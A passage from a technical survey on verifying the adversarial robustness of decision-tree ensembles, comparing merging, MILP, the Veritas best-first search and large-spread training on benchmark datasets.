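The table gives the average time per input for the ordinary models. The times for merging include all ten steps of the binary search. The speed-ups are ratios of the reported times.

| Dataset | MILP | Merging | Speed-up | Speed-up, robust models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer | 0.012 s | 0.001 s | 12 | 9 |
| covtype | 355 s | 3.39 s | 105 | 63 |
| diabetes | 0.061 s | 0.018 s | 3.4 | 5.7 |
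| Fashion-MNIST | 1,150 s | 11.8 s | 97 | 137 |
| HIGGS | 68 min | 1.29 s | 3,163 | 2,511 |
| ijcnn1 | 4.64 s | 0.101 s | 46 | 4.3 |
| MNIST | 367 s | 5.14 s | 71 | 49 |
| webspam | 47.2 s | 0.404 s | 117 | 243 |
| MNIST 2-6 | 23.0 s | 0.585 s | 39 | 25 |

For the ordinary ijcnn1 model, the paper reports a speed-up of 4.6, but the times it lists give 46. Either the ratio or the merging time has a misplaced decimal point. If the time is wrong, it should be about one second, which would make the speed-up close to the robust model's 4.3.

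Chen and colleagues' method is more than 100 times faster than solving MILPs in six of the 18 cases, and more than 1,000 times faster only on HIGGS, where the exact solver took over an hour per input with 300 trees of depth 8. Their abstract is therefore generous in describing the method as hundreds of times faster.

The comparison also uses the slower, minimising form of the MILP. A binary search with yes-or-no MILPs would take roughly a tenth as long. Compared with that search on the ordinary models, merging would be about 300 times faster on HIGGS and around ten times faster on covtype, Fashion-MNIST and webspam, but slower on diabetes. These estimates are rough because the time saved varies between models. On ijcnn1, merging's running time still grew more slowly than the MILP's as the number of trees increased.

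An "unknown" from merging is also less useful than an answer from the MILP because it comes without an attack. Devos and colleagues later addressed this drawback by searching the same graph differently.

The largest practical demonstration used the robustly trained MNIST model for all ten digits. At ε = 0.2, Chen and colleagues certified that 78% of the test images were classified correctly throughout the ball. The model's ordinary accuracy was 98.0%, so about 20% of the images were classified correctly but not certified, though some of these may well be robust. Finding the certified radius took 12.6 seconds per image, compared with about ten minutes for the MILP.

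Andriushchenko and Hein reached 87.5% on the same test set at the larger radius of 0.3 with an exact check that took 5.5 days. With the tree-wise bound alone, they reached 84.2% in 4.6 seconds for all 10,000 images. They had trained their trees, which could be much deeper, to optimize that bound. On this dataset, the training method mattered more than the verifier.

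## Best-first search with upper and lower bounds

Merging combines neighbouring trees in a fixed order, whether or not their worst leaves conflict, and must finish a whole level before it can improve its bound. *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos et al.) introduced Veritas, a verifier that instead builds leaf configurations one leaf at a time. At each step, it extends the partial configuration whose margin could still turn out lowest.

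### Three objections to merging

Merging gives only coarse control over running time, because each level can take far longer than the one before. Devos and colleagues ran merging on ten inputs from covtype, a forest-cover dataset. Two levels took 0.43 seconds per input on average, and three took 11 seconds. With four, the program hit its 8-gigabyte memory limit after eight and a half minutes. Someone with five seconds per input therefore has to use the two-level bound and leave most of that time unused.

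The second objection is that merging is unguided. It builds every joint box in each group, although only the lowest one affects the final sum. In the running example, merging T1 and T2 produces a box with the value +4 that could never have lowered the bound.

Merging also gives no concrete input until every tree is in a single group. Before that, the lowest-valued boxes of two groups may not overlap, so the sum of their values may not be the margin of any input.

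### Building a configuration leaf by leaf

A search state in Veritas consists of one leaf from each of the first m trees, chosen so that their boxes all overlap. The search starts with no leaves chosen. To expand a state, Veritas takes the next tree and creates a new state for each of its leaves that overlaps the leaves already chosen. A complete state has a leaf from every tree and is a leaf configuration. Before the search, Veritas discards leaves whose boxes miss the ℓ∞ ball, so by the overlap lemma from the previous section, the boxes in every complete state share a point in the ball.

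Each state has a score, f = g + h:

- g is the sum of the chosen leaves' values.
- h adds, for each remaining tree, the lowest value among its leaves that overlap the state's box.

Veritas keeps the unexpanded states in an open list and always expands the one with the lowest score. This is A*, a standard algorithm for finding shortest routes, where h plays the part of the estimated distance still to go. (The paper describes the search as a maximisation. The signs here are reversed, so that the search looks for the worst margin.)

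In the running example at ε = 0.2, no leaves are chosen at the root, so its score is the tree-wise bound, −2.5. Expanding T1 gives two states:

| State | T1 | Lowest in T2 | Lowest in T3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 ≤ 0.6 | +2 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| x1 > 0.6 | −1 | +2 | +0.5 | 1.5 |

Every input in the ball belongs to one of these states, so the margin is at least 0.5 everywhere in the ball, and x is certified after one expansion.

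Finding the exact worst margin takes two more expansions. Expanding the first state along T2 gives states with scores of 0.5 and 4.5, and expanding the one with 0.5 along T3 gives scores of 2 and 0.5. The lowest score now belongs to a complete configuration, so the exact worst margin is 0.5. Veritas does not need to expand the state with x1 > 0.6.

The order of the trees still matters, but best-first search needs less work than merging to recover from a bad one. If T3 comes first, the first expansion gives scores of −1, 0.5 and 1.5, which are not enough to certify x. Expanding the −1 state along T1 gives two states that both score 2, so the lowest score on the list is then 0.5. When merging started with T2 and T3, its bound stayed at −2.5 until it had merged all three trees.

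VoTE computes the same three bounds on this example, but it follows each branch to its end, whereas Veritas always expands the branch with the lowest current bound. If x is robust and both methods take the trees in the same order, they should do the same amount of work, since both must split every piece whose bound is zero or less. Best-first order helps when the search has to stop early, because Veritas has already worked mostly on the branches that keep the overall bound low.

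### Why the search cannot miss the worst case

A state's score is a lower bound on the margin of every complete configuration that extends the state. In each remaining tree, the configuration's leaf shares a point with all the leaves already chosen, so Veritas included that leaf when it computed h, and the leaf's value is at least the minimum that h used. Summing over the trees gives the bound. A heuristic like h, which never overestimates the sum that the remaining trees will add, is called admissible.

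The search also loses no configurations. At the start, all of them extend the empty state. When Veritas expands a state, each configuration that extends it also extends the new state containing its next leaf. Every configuration in the ball therefore extends some state on the open list, and its margin is at least that state's score. The lowest score on the list is thus a lower bound on the worst margin, however early the search stops.

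If the state with the lowest score is complete, its h is zero and its score is an actual margin. All other configurations have margins at least as high, so this is the exact worst-case margin.

The bound never gets worse as the search proceeds, because a new state never scores lower than the state it came from. Choosing a leaf shrinks the state's box, which can only remove options in the remaining trees, and the chosen leaf's value is at least the minimum it replaces.

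Veritas still takes exponential time in the worst case, when it visits on the order of n^K states for K trees with n leaves each, the same as merging. But it can reach a complete configuration through only K − 1 smaller states, while merging must first list every joint box at all the earlier levels. Veritas does more work per state, because each score requires checking the state's box against the leaves of all the remaining trees.

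### Finding concrete inputs before the end

A* can take a long time to complete its first configuration. States with few leaves chosen have optimistic scores because h ignores conflicts among the remaining trees, so the search may expand many of them before it goes deep. Veritas therefore runs a second search that gives h less weight, an idea from Anytime Repairing A*.

The effect is easiest to see if we replace each leaf's value with its loss, which is the highest leaf value in its tree minus its own value. The losses are 0 and 3 in T1, and 3 and 0 in T2. In T3, at ε = 0.2, they are 0 for the +1 leaf, 1.5 for −0.5 and 0.5 for +0.5. The best possible sum is 5, so the margin is 5 minus the total loss, and the search now maximizes the total loss. Its score is g + w·h, where the weight w is between 0 and 1.

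With w = 0.5, the state x1 ≤ 0.6 scores 0 + 0.5 × 4.5 = 2.25, and the state x1 > 0.6 scores 3 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 3.25. The search follows the second state to a complete configuration with a loss of 3.5, which is a margin of 1.5. Any point in that configuration's box, such as (0.65, 0.65), has this margin, so 1.5 is an upper bound on the worst margin in the ball, whose true value is 0.5.

Because no loss is negative, g + w·h is at least w(g + h), so the largest loss is at most the loss found divided by w. Here that gives 3.5 ÷ 0.5 = 7, or a margin of at least −2, which is a much weaker bound than the 0.5 that ordinary A* found with one expansion. Devos and colleagues also found that the bounds from A* usually tighten faster and more smoothly, and they use the weighted search mainly to find concrete inputs. Each time Veritas completes a configuration, it can raise w and continue with the same open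 list.

At ε = 0.3, the weighted search follows the same branch but ends in T3's −3 leaf, with a margin of −2. The point (0.7, 0.2) lies in that configuration's box and in the ball, so it is an attack, and r* is at most 0.3.

Veritas computes lower and upper bounds on the worst-case margin. A positive lower bound proves robustness, and a concrete input with a negative margin disproves it. If the search runs out of time before finding either, the gap between the bounds shows how uncertain the margin still is. In a binary search for the radius, these two results give proven lower and upper bounds on r*, respectively.

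By 2024 Veritas had a different way of reaching complete configurations quickly. According to Devos and colleagues, it considers all states whose scores are within a set tolerance of the best and chooses among them by a second score, which can favour deeper states. The solution it finds is within that tolerance of the optimum. This version also detects when a tree has only one reachable leaf left. In the running example, T2 can only give +2 after x1 > 0.6, so it needs no further expansion.

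### Against merging and the exact solver

The published comparison covers seven datasets and uses boosted ensembles with the same numbers of trees and depths as those of Chen and colleagues. For each dataset, the table gives the average certified radius as a share of the exact r* and the average time per input.

| Dataset | Merging ÷ r* | Veritas ÷ r* | MILP time | Merging time | Veritas time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
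| covtype | 56.9% | 99.2% | 37.3 s | 2.88 s | 0.51 s |
| Fashion-MNIST | 86.8% | 90.8% | 85.2 s | 0.25 s | 6.47 s |
| HIGGS | 46.3% | 88.1% | 44 min | 2.87 s | 1.45 s |
| ijcnn1 | 90.0% | 99.5% | 9.31 s | 2.82 s | 0.33 s |
| MNIST | 83.5% | 85.5% | 30.2 s | 4.26 s | 2.21 s |
| webspam | 68.5% | 94.7% | 36.2 s | 1.17 s | 1.34 s |
| MNIST 2-6 | 91.7% | 95.1% | 0.66 s | 0.07 s | 1.60 s |

Veritas certified a larger radius on every dataset, and the radius was almost twice as large on HIGGS. The gain was only 2 to 4 percentage points on the three image datasets. Devos and colleagues write that Veritas came within 5% of r* on four datasets, but by their figures it did so on only three, and the gap on webspam was 5.3%.

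Merging does worse here on covtype and HIGGS than in its original paper, where it certified 79% of r* on both. The newer figures are probably more reliable, because the original ratios for these two datasets compared averages over different numbers of inputs. However, the models differ between the two papers. Devos and colleagues tuned the learning rate themselves, and their MNIST model has an average r* of 10.4 grey levels, or 0.041 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.011 for the original model.

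Neither method is consistently faster. Veritas took less time on four datasets and merging on three, by a factor of more than 20 on Fashion-MNIST and MNIST 2-6. Merging's first level removes many contradictory pairs of leaves very quickly, without the overhead of computing scores. But its times are much less predictable. On covtype they had a mean of 2.9 seconds and a standard deviation of 32, while the times for Veritas varied by less than a tenth of a second. Merging often failed with a memory limit of 4 gigabytes and needed 8, while Veritas never used more than 150 megabytes.

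On MNIST 2-6, with 1,000 trees, the MILP solver found the exact r* in 0.66 seconds on average, less than half the time Veritas needed for a lower bound. Devos and colleagues could not explain this result, but they note that the MILP formulation performs better with a current solver than earlier papers had reported, and that an exact answer may sometimes justify a longer run time.

The MILP solver also maintains upper and lower bounds on r*, but these usually stay far apart until just before it finishes, so stopping it early saves little time. Stopping each run once the bounds were within 20% of each other would have cut 12 minutes from its total of 114 hours over all seven datasets. Veritas took 2.7 hours in total, and 82% of its answers were within 20% of the exact radius.

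The time per input matters most for large datasets. At their speeds on HIGGS, the solver would take more than eight years to check 100,000 inputs one after another, and Veritas would take less than two days. Both treat every input as a new problem. Cascioli, Devos and colleagues aimed to reduce this repeated work in *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*.

### A closer look at MNIST

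An earlier test, which the published paper omits, compared Veritas with merging on an MNIST model with 50 trees of depth 5. Each run searched for the smallest distance from an image at which a given wrong digit could outscore the right one. The 1,260 runs took ten binary-search steps each, which required 12,600 bounds on the model's output. Each method had ten seconds and 4 gigabytes of memory per bound.

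Veritas gave a tighter bound in all 12,600 calculations. In 15.5% of the cases, the tighter bound changed the course of the binary search and led to a larger certified radius. In the rest, both methods certified the same radius, because the search needs only the sign of the bound.

Veritas's clearest advantage was that it could prove its radius optimal in 99% of the cases. It found a concrete adversarial input at one distance and proved that none existed at a slightly smaller one. Grey levels are whole numbers, so the radius is exact once only one whole number fits between the two distances. Merging may also have found the right radius in most of these cases, but it could not prove that the radius was optimal.

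Veritas also reached merging's best bound sooner in 98% of the calculations, and more than 1,000 times sooner in 59%. These speed-ups are far larger than any in the published table, where merging is sometimes faster. But the MNIST test measured how long Veritas took to match a bound that merging may have used its whole time limit to reach. The published times are for complete radius searches, which makes them a better guide to what a user would gain.

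### Where the gaps remain

Robustness checks are comparatively easy because inputs in a small ball can reach only a few leaves of each tree. Harder tests, also missing from the published paper, involved finding the highest output an ensemble can give anywhere in its input space. They covered four datasets and ensembles of 50 to 400 trees. With two minutes per problem, Veritas produced tighter bounds than merging in every case, but in two cases on Allstate, an insurance claims dataset, it found no concrete input in time.

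A further set of 2,160 random problems per dataset restricted features to random ranges, so that between a tenth and nearly all of the leaves were reachable. The table shows how often each method found the exact optimum within 30 seconds for the smallest and largest ensembles in the detailed results.

| Dataset | Veritas, 25 trees | Veritas, 200 trees | Merging, 25 trees | Merging, 200 trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
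| Allstate | 85.8% | 10.0% | 11.1% | 5.3% |
| California housing | 100% | 86.7% | 74.2% | 17.5% |
| covtype | 100% | 46.4% | 42.5% | 8.1% |
| HIGGS | 74.7% | 13.6% | 16.4% | 6.7% |

Depth had a similar effect. On HIGGS, Veritas solved 78.3% of the problems exactly at depth 3 but only 7.5% at depth 8. On California housing, which has just ten features, it still solved 90.3% at depth 8.

When Veritas did not finish, its upper and lower bounds were often close enough to be useful. The gap between them was at most half of the upper bound in more than 95% of the problems on three of the datasets, and in 69% on HIGGS. For merging, the share was between 3% and 11%. A gap of that size might still be too wide to certify anything, since certification depends on whether the worst margin is above or below zero.

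Besides serving as attacks, concrete inputs can reveal unexpected model behaviour. Devos and colleagues examined a football model that predicts whether a shot will become a goal, and used Veritas to generate 200 shots from outside the penalty area with the highest predicted chance of scoring. Many were in front of the goal, as expected, but others were close to the corner flags, which a bound alone would not have shown. The training data contained 11 shots from within five metres of a corner, and 8 of them were goals, probably because the people who labelled the matches recorded a kick from there as a pass unless it went in or forced a save.

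*OC-space* (2026) questions whether a guided search is always necessary. It argues that although the number of leaf configurations can grow exponentially, listing them all is often feasible in practice. Many verification questions can then be answered by a simple search through the list, in time linear or quadratic in its length, and this can be faster than a verifier designed for one task. Feasibility must depend heavily on the data, since VoTE could not complete the list for just five trees on handwritten digits.

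### Several classes at once

In the MNIST test, each search ended when the chosen wrong digit outscored the right one, although a third digit might have scored higher still. Devos and colleagues found this weakness in 2024 in the usual one-versus-other reduction, which compares an attack's target class with each of the other classes in a separate search.

A single tree is enough to show the problem. Suppose it splits on x1 at 0.5 and its leaves hold probabilities for three classes:

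| x1 | Class 0 | Class 1 | Class 2 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ≤ 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 2 |
| > 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 1 |

The input is x1 = 0.4, with ε = 0.2, and the attacker wants class 0. One search checks whether class 0 can beat class 1 and finds that it can, by 0.20, in the left leaf. The other checks whether class 0 can beat class 2 and finds that it can, also by 0.20, in the right leaf. However, the tree never predicts class 0, so the success of both searches does not show that the attack is possible.

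Treating such cases as impossible would also be a mistake. If the right leaf is split again at 0.55 and the new leaf beyond it has probabilities 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, the two searches return the same inputs as before, because the largest lead for each pair is still 0.20. Neither input belongs to class 0, but the attack is now possible, since any x1 between 0.55 and 0.6 gives class 0.

The repair is to optimise against all the rivals together. For target class 0, Veritas looks for the input in the ball that maximises

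F0(x) − max(F1(x), F2(x), …),

where Fc is the ensemble's total for class c. A positive value means that the model predicts class 0 at that input. To score a partial configuration, Veritas assumes the best case for the attacker in each tree that is still open. It adds the highest reachable value for class 0 and, separately for each rival, the lowest reachable value. It then subtracts the largest of the rivals' totals from the total for class 0.

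This score is never too low. For any input in the state's box, class 0 gets at most its optimistic total and each rival gets at least its pessimistic total, so the strongest rival gets at least the largest of these pessimistic totals. Choosing another leaf only narrows the options, so the score can't rise, and the earlier argument about the open list applies with the signs reversed.

For the tree with two leaves, the root's score is 0.35 − 0.15 = 0.20, which is inconclusive. Expanding the root gives −0.15 on both sides, which proves that no allowed perturbation can produce class 0. With the third leaf, the root's score is 0.25, and expanding it gives −0.15, −0.15 and +0.10, where +0.10 corresponds to a successful attack.

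With a small change, the search can also check ordinary robustness. If class 0 is the true class, minimising the same expression shows whether any other class can outscore it, using one search instead of one per rival class.

Devos and colleagues tested the method on seven datasets with 4 to 26 classes, using boosted ensembles and random forests. For each correctly classified input in their sample, they tried every wrong class as a target, giving 136,000 questions for each type of model. A case was inconclusive when the target class could outscore each other class separately, but the search found no input that the model assigned to the target class.

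On a dataset of printed letters with 26 classes, 30% of the questions for boosted trees were inconclusive. The multi-class search settled these, finding the attack possible in 14% of all questions and impossible in 16%, so guessing either way would have been wrong about half the time. For boosted trees on MNIST, the attack was possible in nearly all the inconclusive cases. For forests on bean, a dataset of dry bean measurements, it was impossible in four out of five.

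The paper's introduction describes the inconclusive cases as incorrect results of robustness checking in general. That is too broad, because all the questions concerned targeted attacks.

With boosted trees, searching over all classes together is slower than comparing them in pairs, because each class has its own ensemble. For the letters, the multi-class search handled 520 trees, while each pairwise search handled 40. The multi-class search took 0.15 seconds per question on average, compared with 0.02 for all the pairwise searches together. A random forest uses the same trees for every class, so one multi-class search replaces 25 pairwise searches without adding trees. For the random forest, the multi-class search took 0.02 seconds, compared with 0.21 for the pairwise searches.

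Devos and colleagues kept these models small, with 5 to 20 boosted trees per class or 10 to 40 trees per forest, so that they could compare the two methods without any search timing out. On larger models, the multi-class search would still give upper and lower bounds, but the experiments don't show how tight those bounds would be.

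## Training ensembles so that the tree-by-tree bound is exact

Exact verification of an already trained ensemble can take exponential time in the worst case, because leaves in different trees may conflict, meaning that no single input reaches them all. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by restricting the ensemble during training so that some input in the ball always reaches the worst reachable leaf of every tree at once. The tree-wise bound then equals the true worst margin, and exact verification takes a single pass through the trees.

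### The large-spread condition

An ensemble is large-spread at ε if any two thresholds on the same feature in different trees are more than 2ε apart. Thresholds within one tree can be arbitrarily close together.

The running example fails this test at every ε, because T2 and T3 both split x1 at 0.4. At ε = 0.2, T1's x1 threshold of 0.6 is also too close to theirs, because the gap would have to exceed 0.4.

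Two changes make the example large-spread. We move T2's threshold from 0.4 to 0.1, and we remove T3's split on x1 by letting T3 give −0.5 wherever x2 > 0.6. Now only T3 splits on x2, and only T1 and T2 split on x1, at 0.6 and 0.1. These two thresholds are 0.5 apart, so the ensemble is large-spread for every ε below 0.25. T3's thresholds, 0.2 and 0.6, would be too close at ε = 0.2 if they were in different trees, but the large-spread condition doesn't restrict thresholds within one tree.

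### Why attacks on different trees never conflict

For each feature k, the ℓ∞ ball covers the interval from x_k − ε to x_k + ε. Any two thresholds for feature k inside this interval are at most 2ε apart, so in a large-spread ensemble they must belong to the same tree. Therefore, at most one tree has splits on feature k whose outcomes can change within the ball.

Let z_i be an input in the ball where tree i has its worst value. We can build a single input z where every tree has its worst value. For each feature, z takes its value from z_i if tree i owns the feature, or from x if no tree owns it. Every feature of z is within ε of x, so z lies in the ball. Tree i has the same value at z as at z_i because the two inputs agree on the features it owns, and its splits on other features have the same outcome everywhere in the ball.

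So all the trees have their worst values at z. The tree-wise bound is the sum of these values, so it equals the margin at z. No input in the ball can have a lower margin, so the bound is exact.

This argument resembles the one for stumps, where the worst margin separates by feature. Here each tree has its own group of features, but the groups depend on the input. At ε = 0.2, perturbing x1 can affect only T1 when x1 is near 0.5, and only T2 when x1 is near 0.2. The argument also requires that each feature can change by the full ε regardless of how much the others change, and under most other norms exact verification remains NP-hard even for large-spread boosted ensembles.

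### Counting votes

The 2023 method applies to majority-vote forests with an odd number of trees, m, so there are no ties. For each tree, the verifier uses the single-tree algorithm to find the distance from x to the nearest leaf with the wrong label. It then counts the trees for which this distance is at most ε. If they form a majority, one input can flip them all, and x is not robust. Otherwise x is robust, provided that the forest classifies it correctly.

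In an ordinary forest, this count could overestimate the danger, because trees such as the original T1 and T2 never turn negative at the same input.

Calzavara and colleagues give a running time of O(N + m log m) for a forest with N nodes and m trees. The m log m term comes from sorting the trees' distances, which their algorithm does because it also handles other norms. For ℓ∞, counting the trees whose distance is within ε is enough, so the running time drops to O(N). Sorting is still useful for ℓ∞ because it gives the median distance, which equals the forest's r* if it is no larger than the ε for which the forest is large-spread.

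In the repaired example, the trees' distances from x = (0.5, 0.5) are just over 0.1 for T1, 0.4 for T2 and just over 0.1 for T3. The median is just over 0.1, so if the trees voted, the vote would not be robust at ε = 0.2. At (0.65, 0.65), for example, T1 and T3 would both vote −1, but the sum of the trees' values is −1 + 2 − 0.5 = 0.5, which is still positive. A verifier for votes therefore can't certify an ensemble that adds up its trees' values.

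### Adding up the largest gains

*Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2025) extends the method from votes to sums. In a vote, every tree counts equally, so an attacker should start with the trees that are easiest to flip. In a boosted ensemble, leaves also differ in how much they change the total, so the attacker generally has to weigh that change against the perturbation needed to reach the leaf. This trade-off doesn't arise for ℓ∞, because changing one feature doesn't reduce how much the others can change.

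The algorithm works with the adversarial gain of each leaf, which is how far the margin falls when the input moves from its original leaf in that tree to the new one. It finds the largest gain within reach in each tree and subtracts the sum of these gains from the margin at x. For the repaired example at ε = 0.2, the gains are:

| Tree | Value at x | Worst value in the ball | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
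| T1 | +2 | −1 | 3 |
| T2 | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| T3 | +1 | −0.5 | 1.5 |

The margin at x is 5 and the gains add up to 4.5, which leaves 0.5. Adding up the worst values gives the same result, −1 + 2 − 0.5 = 0.5. The two calculations always agree because each gain is the tree's value at x minus its worst value, so the values at x cancel out. The exact worst margin is also 0.5, reached at any input in the ball where both features exceed 0.6.

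For ℓ∞, this is the calculation that Andriushchenko and Hein published in 2019, with the same linear running time. The new guarantee is that a negative result for a large-spread ensemble means an attack exists, whereas before it meant "unknown". A slower version of the algorithm also constructs the attack by adding up the shifts that lead to each tree's worst leaf, then checks the prediction on the perturbed input.

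### Pushing a forest's thresholds apart

Ordinary training does not produce large-spread ensembles. The simplest remedy would be to train a big forest and keep only trees that are compatible with each other, but Calzavara and colleagues prove that deciding whether a forest contains s such trees is NP-hard. Their proof reduces the clique problem to this one. Each node of a graph becomes a tree, and two trees share a feature, with the same threshold, exactly when no edge joins their nodes. A large-spread set of s trees then corresponds to a clique of s nodes.

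In practice, any two trees in the forests trained with scikit-learn already violated the condition, because a few important features appeared in many trees, often with the same thresholds.

Their training algorithm therefore also moves thresholds. It first trains an ordinary forest with two to six times as many trees as it needs, and picks one at random. It then repeatedly takes the tree with the fewest features in conflict with the trees already chosen. For each pair of thresholds that are too close, it draws a random amount, then lowers the smaller threshold and raises the larger one by that amount. Moving one pair apart can push a threshold too close to a third, so the algorithm goes over the whole ensemble again, up to 100 or 500 times. If conflicts remain, it discards the new tree and tries another.

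The random amount lies either between 0.5ε and ε or between ε and 1.5ε. If ε = 0.015 and two trees split the same pixel at 0.40 and 0.41, the gap between the thresholds must grow from 0.01 to more than 0.03. The smaller range widens it to between 0.025 and 0.04, so a second pass may be necessary. The larger range always separates this pair in one pass, but it moves the thresholds further from their trained values. The algorithm does not refit the leaves afterwards in either case.

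Training fails if the algorithm runs out of trees before it has m compatible ones. To make this less likely, Calzavara and colleagues sometimes split the features into as many as six groups, train a large-spread forest with fewer trees on each group and merge the forests. Trees from different groups share no features, so they are always compatible. However, no tree can combine features from different groups. Most of the best models used a single group, but all the large forests for webspam needed five or six.

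Training took less than two and a half minutes for forests of up to 75 trees. With 101 trees of depth 6 and the largest ε tested, it took 137 seconds on handwritten 2s and 6s and 1,835 seconds on webspam. Many values of webspam's important features cluster near zero, and so do the thresholds, which makes the thresholds hard to separate.

### Excluding thresholds in LightGBM

Boosting grows trees one after another, so it can enforce the condition during training. Calzavara and colleagues modified LightGBM, a widely used boosting library, to record every threshold it uses. Once a tree has split feature f at v, no later tree may split f within 2ε of v. The algorithm picks the best splits still allowed for each later tree and fits the leaf values to those splits.

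Each threshold blocks an interval of width 4ε on its feature for all later trees, which can therefore run out of places to split. At most 34 trees can split on a feature scaled from 0 to 1 when ε = 0.015, and at most ten when ε = 0.05. With the eight features of the diabetes dataset and ε = 0.05, a large-spread ensemble could have 80 stumps, but no more than ten trees if each tree used all eight features. These limits can be reached only if the thresholds are ideally spaced. LightGBM can split a yes-or-no feature in only one place, so after one tree has used it, the others can't.

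Training stops when no useful split is left, even if the ensemble has fewer trees than the user asked for. Calzavara and colleagues found that this did not hurt accuracy in their experiments, which mostly used datasets with hundreds of features.

### How the forests performed

The 2023 experiments compared large-spread forests with ordinary forests of the same size on four two-class datasets. They used only T-shirts and dresses from Fashion-MNIST, and only 2s and 6s from MNIST. REWEMA is a malware dataset with 630 features. The table gives the results for 101 trees of depth 6 at the largest ε tested on each dataset. Some robust accuracies for ordinary forests are ranges because Silva ran for at most one second per input.

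| Dataset | ε | Accuracy: ordinary | Accuracy: large-spread | Robust accuracy: ordinary | Robust accuracy: large-spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.015 | 96% | 92% | 50–52% | 89% |
| MNIST 2-6 | 0.015 | 99% | 99% | 62–72% | 94% |
| REWEMA | 0.015 | 98% | 88% | 78% | 88% |
| webspam | 0.0006 | 94% | 85% | 81% | 82% |

On the two image datasets, the large-spread forests were far more robust and lost little or no accuracy. On Webspam, accuracy fell by nine percentage points and robust accuracy rose by only one. With 25 trees of depth 4, accuracy never fell by more than two points, because a small forest has fewer thresholds to separate.

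The condition is meant to make verification easy, so the added robustness is a side effect. Calzavara and colleagues suggest that attacks cannot easily affect several trees at once when the trees' thresholds are far apart. They also found that on REWEMA and webspam, the large-spread forests relied more on features with widely scattered values, where a small shift rarely crosses a threshold. Part of the gain may come from tuning, since they chose the large-spread forests' training settings by the average of accuracy and robustness on held-out data.

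Calzavara and colleagues compared speed on the MNIST forests at ε = 0.015, allowing 60 seconds and 64 gigabytes of memory per image. Their verifier, CARVE, checked the large-spread forest on the whole test set of about 4,200 images in 129 seconds, using 0.03 gigabytes. Silva took 14,448 seconds on the ordinary forest, reached the memory limit and left 190 images undecided. Raising the time limit to three minutes per image still left 166 undecided, and raising it to ten minutes left the same 166.

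CARVE's 129 seconds is slow for such a simple calculation. Andriushchenko and Hein's tree-wise bound took a few seconds for 10,000 images on an ensemble with much deeper trees. Much of CARVE's time may be overhead from running and timing the program separately for each image.

### How the boosted ensembles performed

The accuracy problem largely disappeared with boosting. Calzavara and colleagues trained ordinary and large-spread ensembles with LightGBM, using up to 500 trees and choosing the settings by accuracy alone. Both kinds had the same accuracy to the nearest percentage point in all nine ℓ∞ tests, with 97% on Fashion-MNIST and 99% on MNIST 2-6 and webspam.

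The table gives robust accuracy and verification time, with times totaled over 500 test inputs. Silva was limited to ten seconds per input in the robustness tests. CARVE-GBM is the version of CARVE for boosted ensembles.

| Dataset | ε | Robust accuracy: ordinary | Robust accuracy: large-spread | Silva, ordinary model | CARVE-GBM, large-spread model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.005 | 92–94% | 96% | 172 s | 12 s |
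| Fashion-MNIST | 0.01 | 69–93% | 89% | 290 s | 3 s |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.015 | 47–89% | 88% | 3,448 s | 4 s |
| MNIST 2-6 | 0.01 | 98% | 99% | 1 s | 13 s |
| MNIST 2-6 | 0.02 | 91–95% | 98% | 4 s | 4 s |
| MNIST 2-6 | 0.03 | 75–95% | 97% | 3 s | 3 s |
| webspam | 0.0004 | 82–98% | 97% | 216 s | 5 s |
| webspam | 0.0006 | 71–97% | 97% | 989 s | 4 s |
| webspam | 0.0008 | 61–97% | 96% | 2,142 s | 4 s |

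The large-spread model was definitely more robust in four of the nine tests (the three on MNIST and the first on Fashion-MNIST). In the other five, the range for the ordinary model is too wide to tell which was more robust, so the large-spread model's only clear advantage is having an exact figure.

On MNIST at ε = 0.03, Silva needed only three seconds for 500 images in the timing test, but in the robustness test it left about 20% of the images undecided after ten seconds each. Calzavara and colleagues used the most accurate ordinary model for the robustness test, whereas for the timing test they trained an ordinary model with as many trees and nodes as the large-spread model. They had no clear explanation for Silva's speed on MNIST, but the contrast suggests that the large-spread model there was much smaller than the most accurate ordinary one. If so, the large-spread model was easy to verify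 partly because it was small, and an ordinary ensemble of that size would have been easy to verify too.

On Fashion-MNIST, with at most 32 leaves per tree, CARVE-GBM's speed advantage over the older verifiers increased, as expected, from about 10 times to more than 400 times as the ensembles grew to 125 trees. The older verifiers had a limit of 30 seconds per input, so their true times could be longer.

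Silva was the only competitor for ℓ∞ in both papers, which favors the new method. Neither paper tests VoTE, which used far less memory than Silva in the 2021 comparison, or Veritas, the best-first search of Devos and colleagues. The new method is also less needed for boosted ensembles, since *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* found ordinary boosted trees far easier to verify than random forests. Still, none of these tools can guarantee linear-time verification for an arbitrary ensemble.

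Calzavara and colleagues also compared their two kinds of large-spread model, with 101 trees each. On webspam at ε = 0.0006, the boosted model had 97% accuracy and 96% robust accuracy, compared with 85% and 82% for the forest. They credit boosting, but the way each method sets thresholds could matter as much, and the comparison can't separate the two effects. The forest algorithm moves already-chosen thresholds at random, while the modified LightGBM chooses the best splits that the condition allows.

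### Spam detection with few features

Images are an easy test for large-spread training because they have so many features. Two Twitter spam datasets are closer to ordinary tabular data, with 15 features per account in one and 25 per link in the other. One test on these datasets let every feature move by up to a set number of standard deviations, which is an ℓ∞ ball after rescaling, and required the ensemble's raw score to change by no more than a fixed amount.

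For accounts, each feature could move by 0.1 standard deviations. The large-spread model was 93% accurate, two points below the best ordinary model. For links, each feature could move by 1.5 standard deviations, so thresholds in different trees had to be more than three standard deviations apart. The large-spread model was still 99% accurate, the same as the ordinary model. Both large-spread models met the requirement on every test input, and checking all 63,401 links took four seconds.

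The requirement was weak because it allowed the score to change by 5 for accounts and by 15 for links. LightGBM converts the score to a probability with the logistic function, so a change of 5 can raise the estimated probability of spam from 50% to 99.3%. An input can therefore pass this test even if its predicted class changes within the ball, which makes the good accuracy more informative than the perfect pass rate.

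### What the guarantee costs

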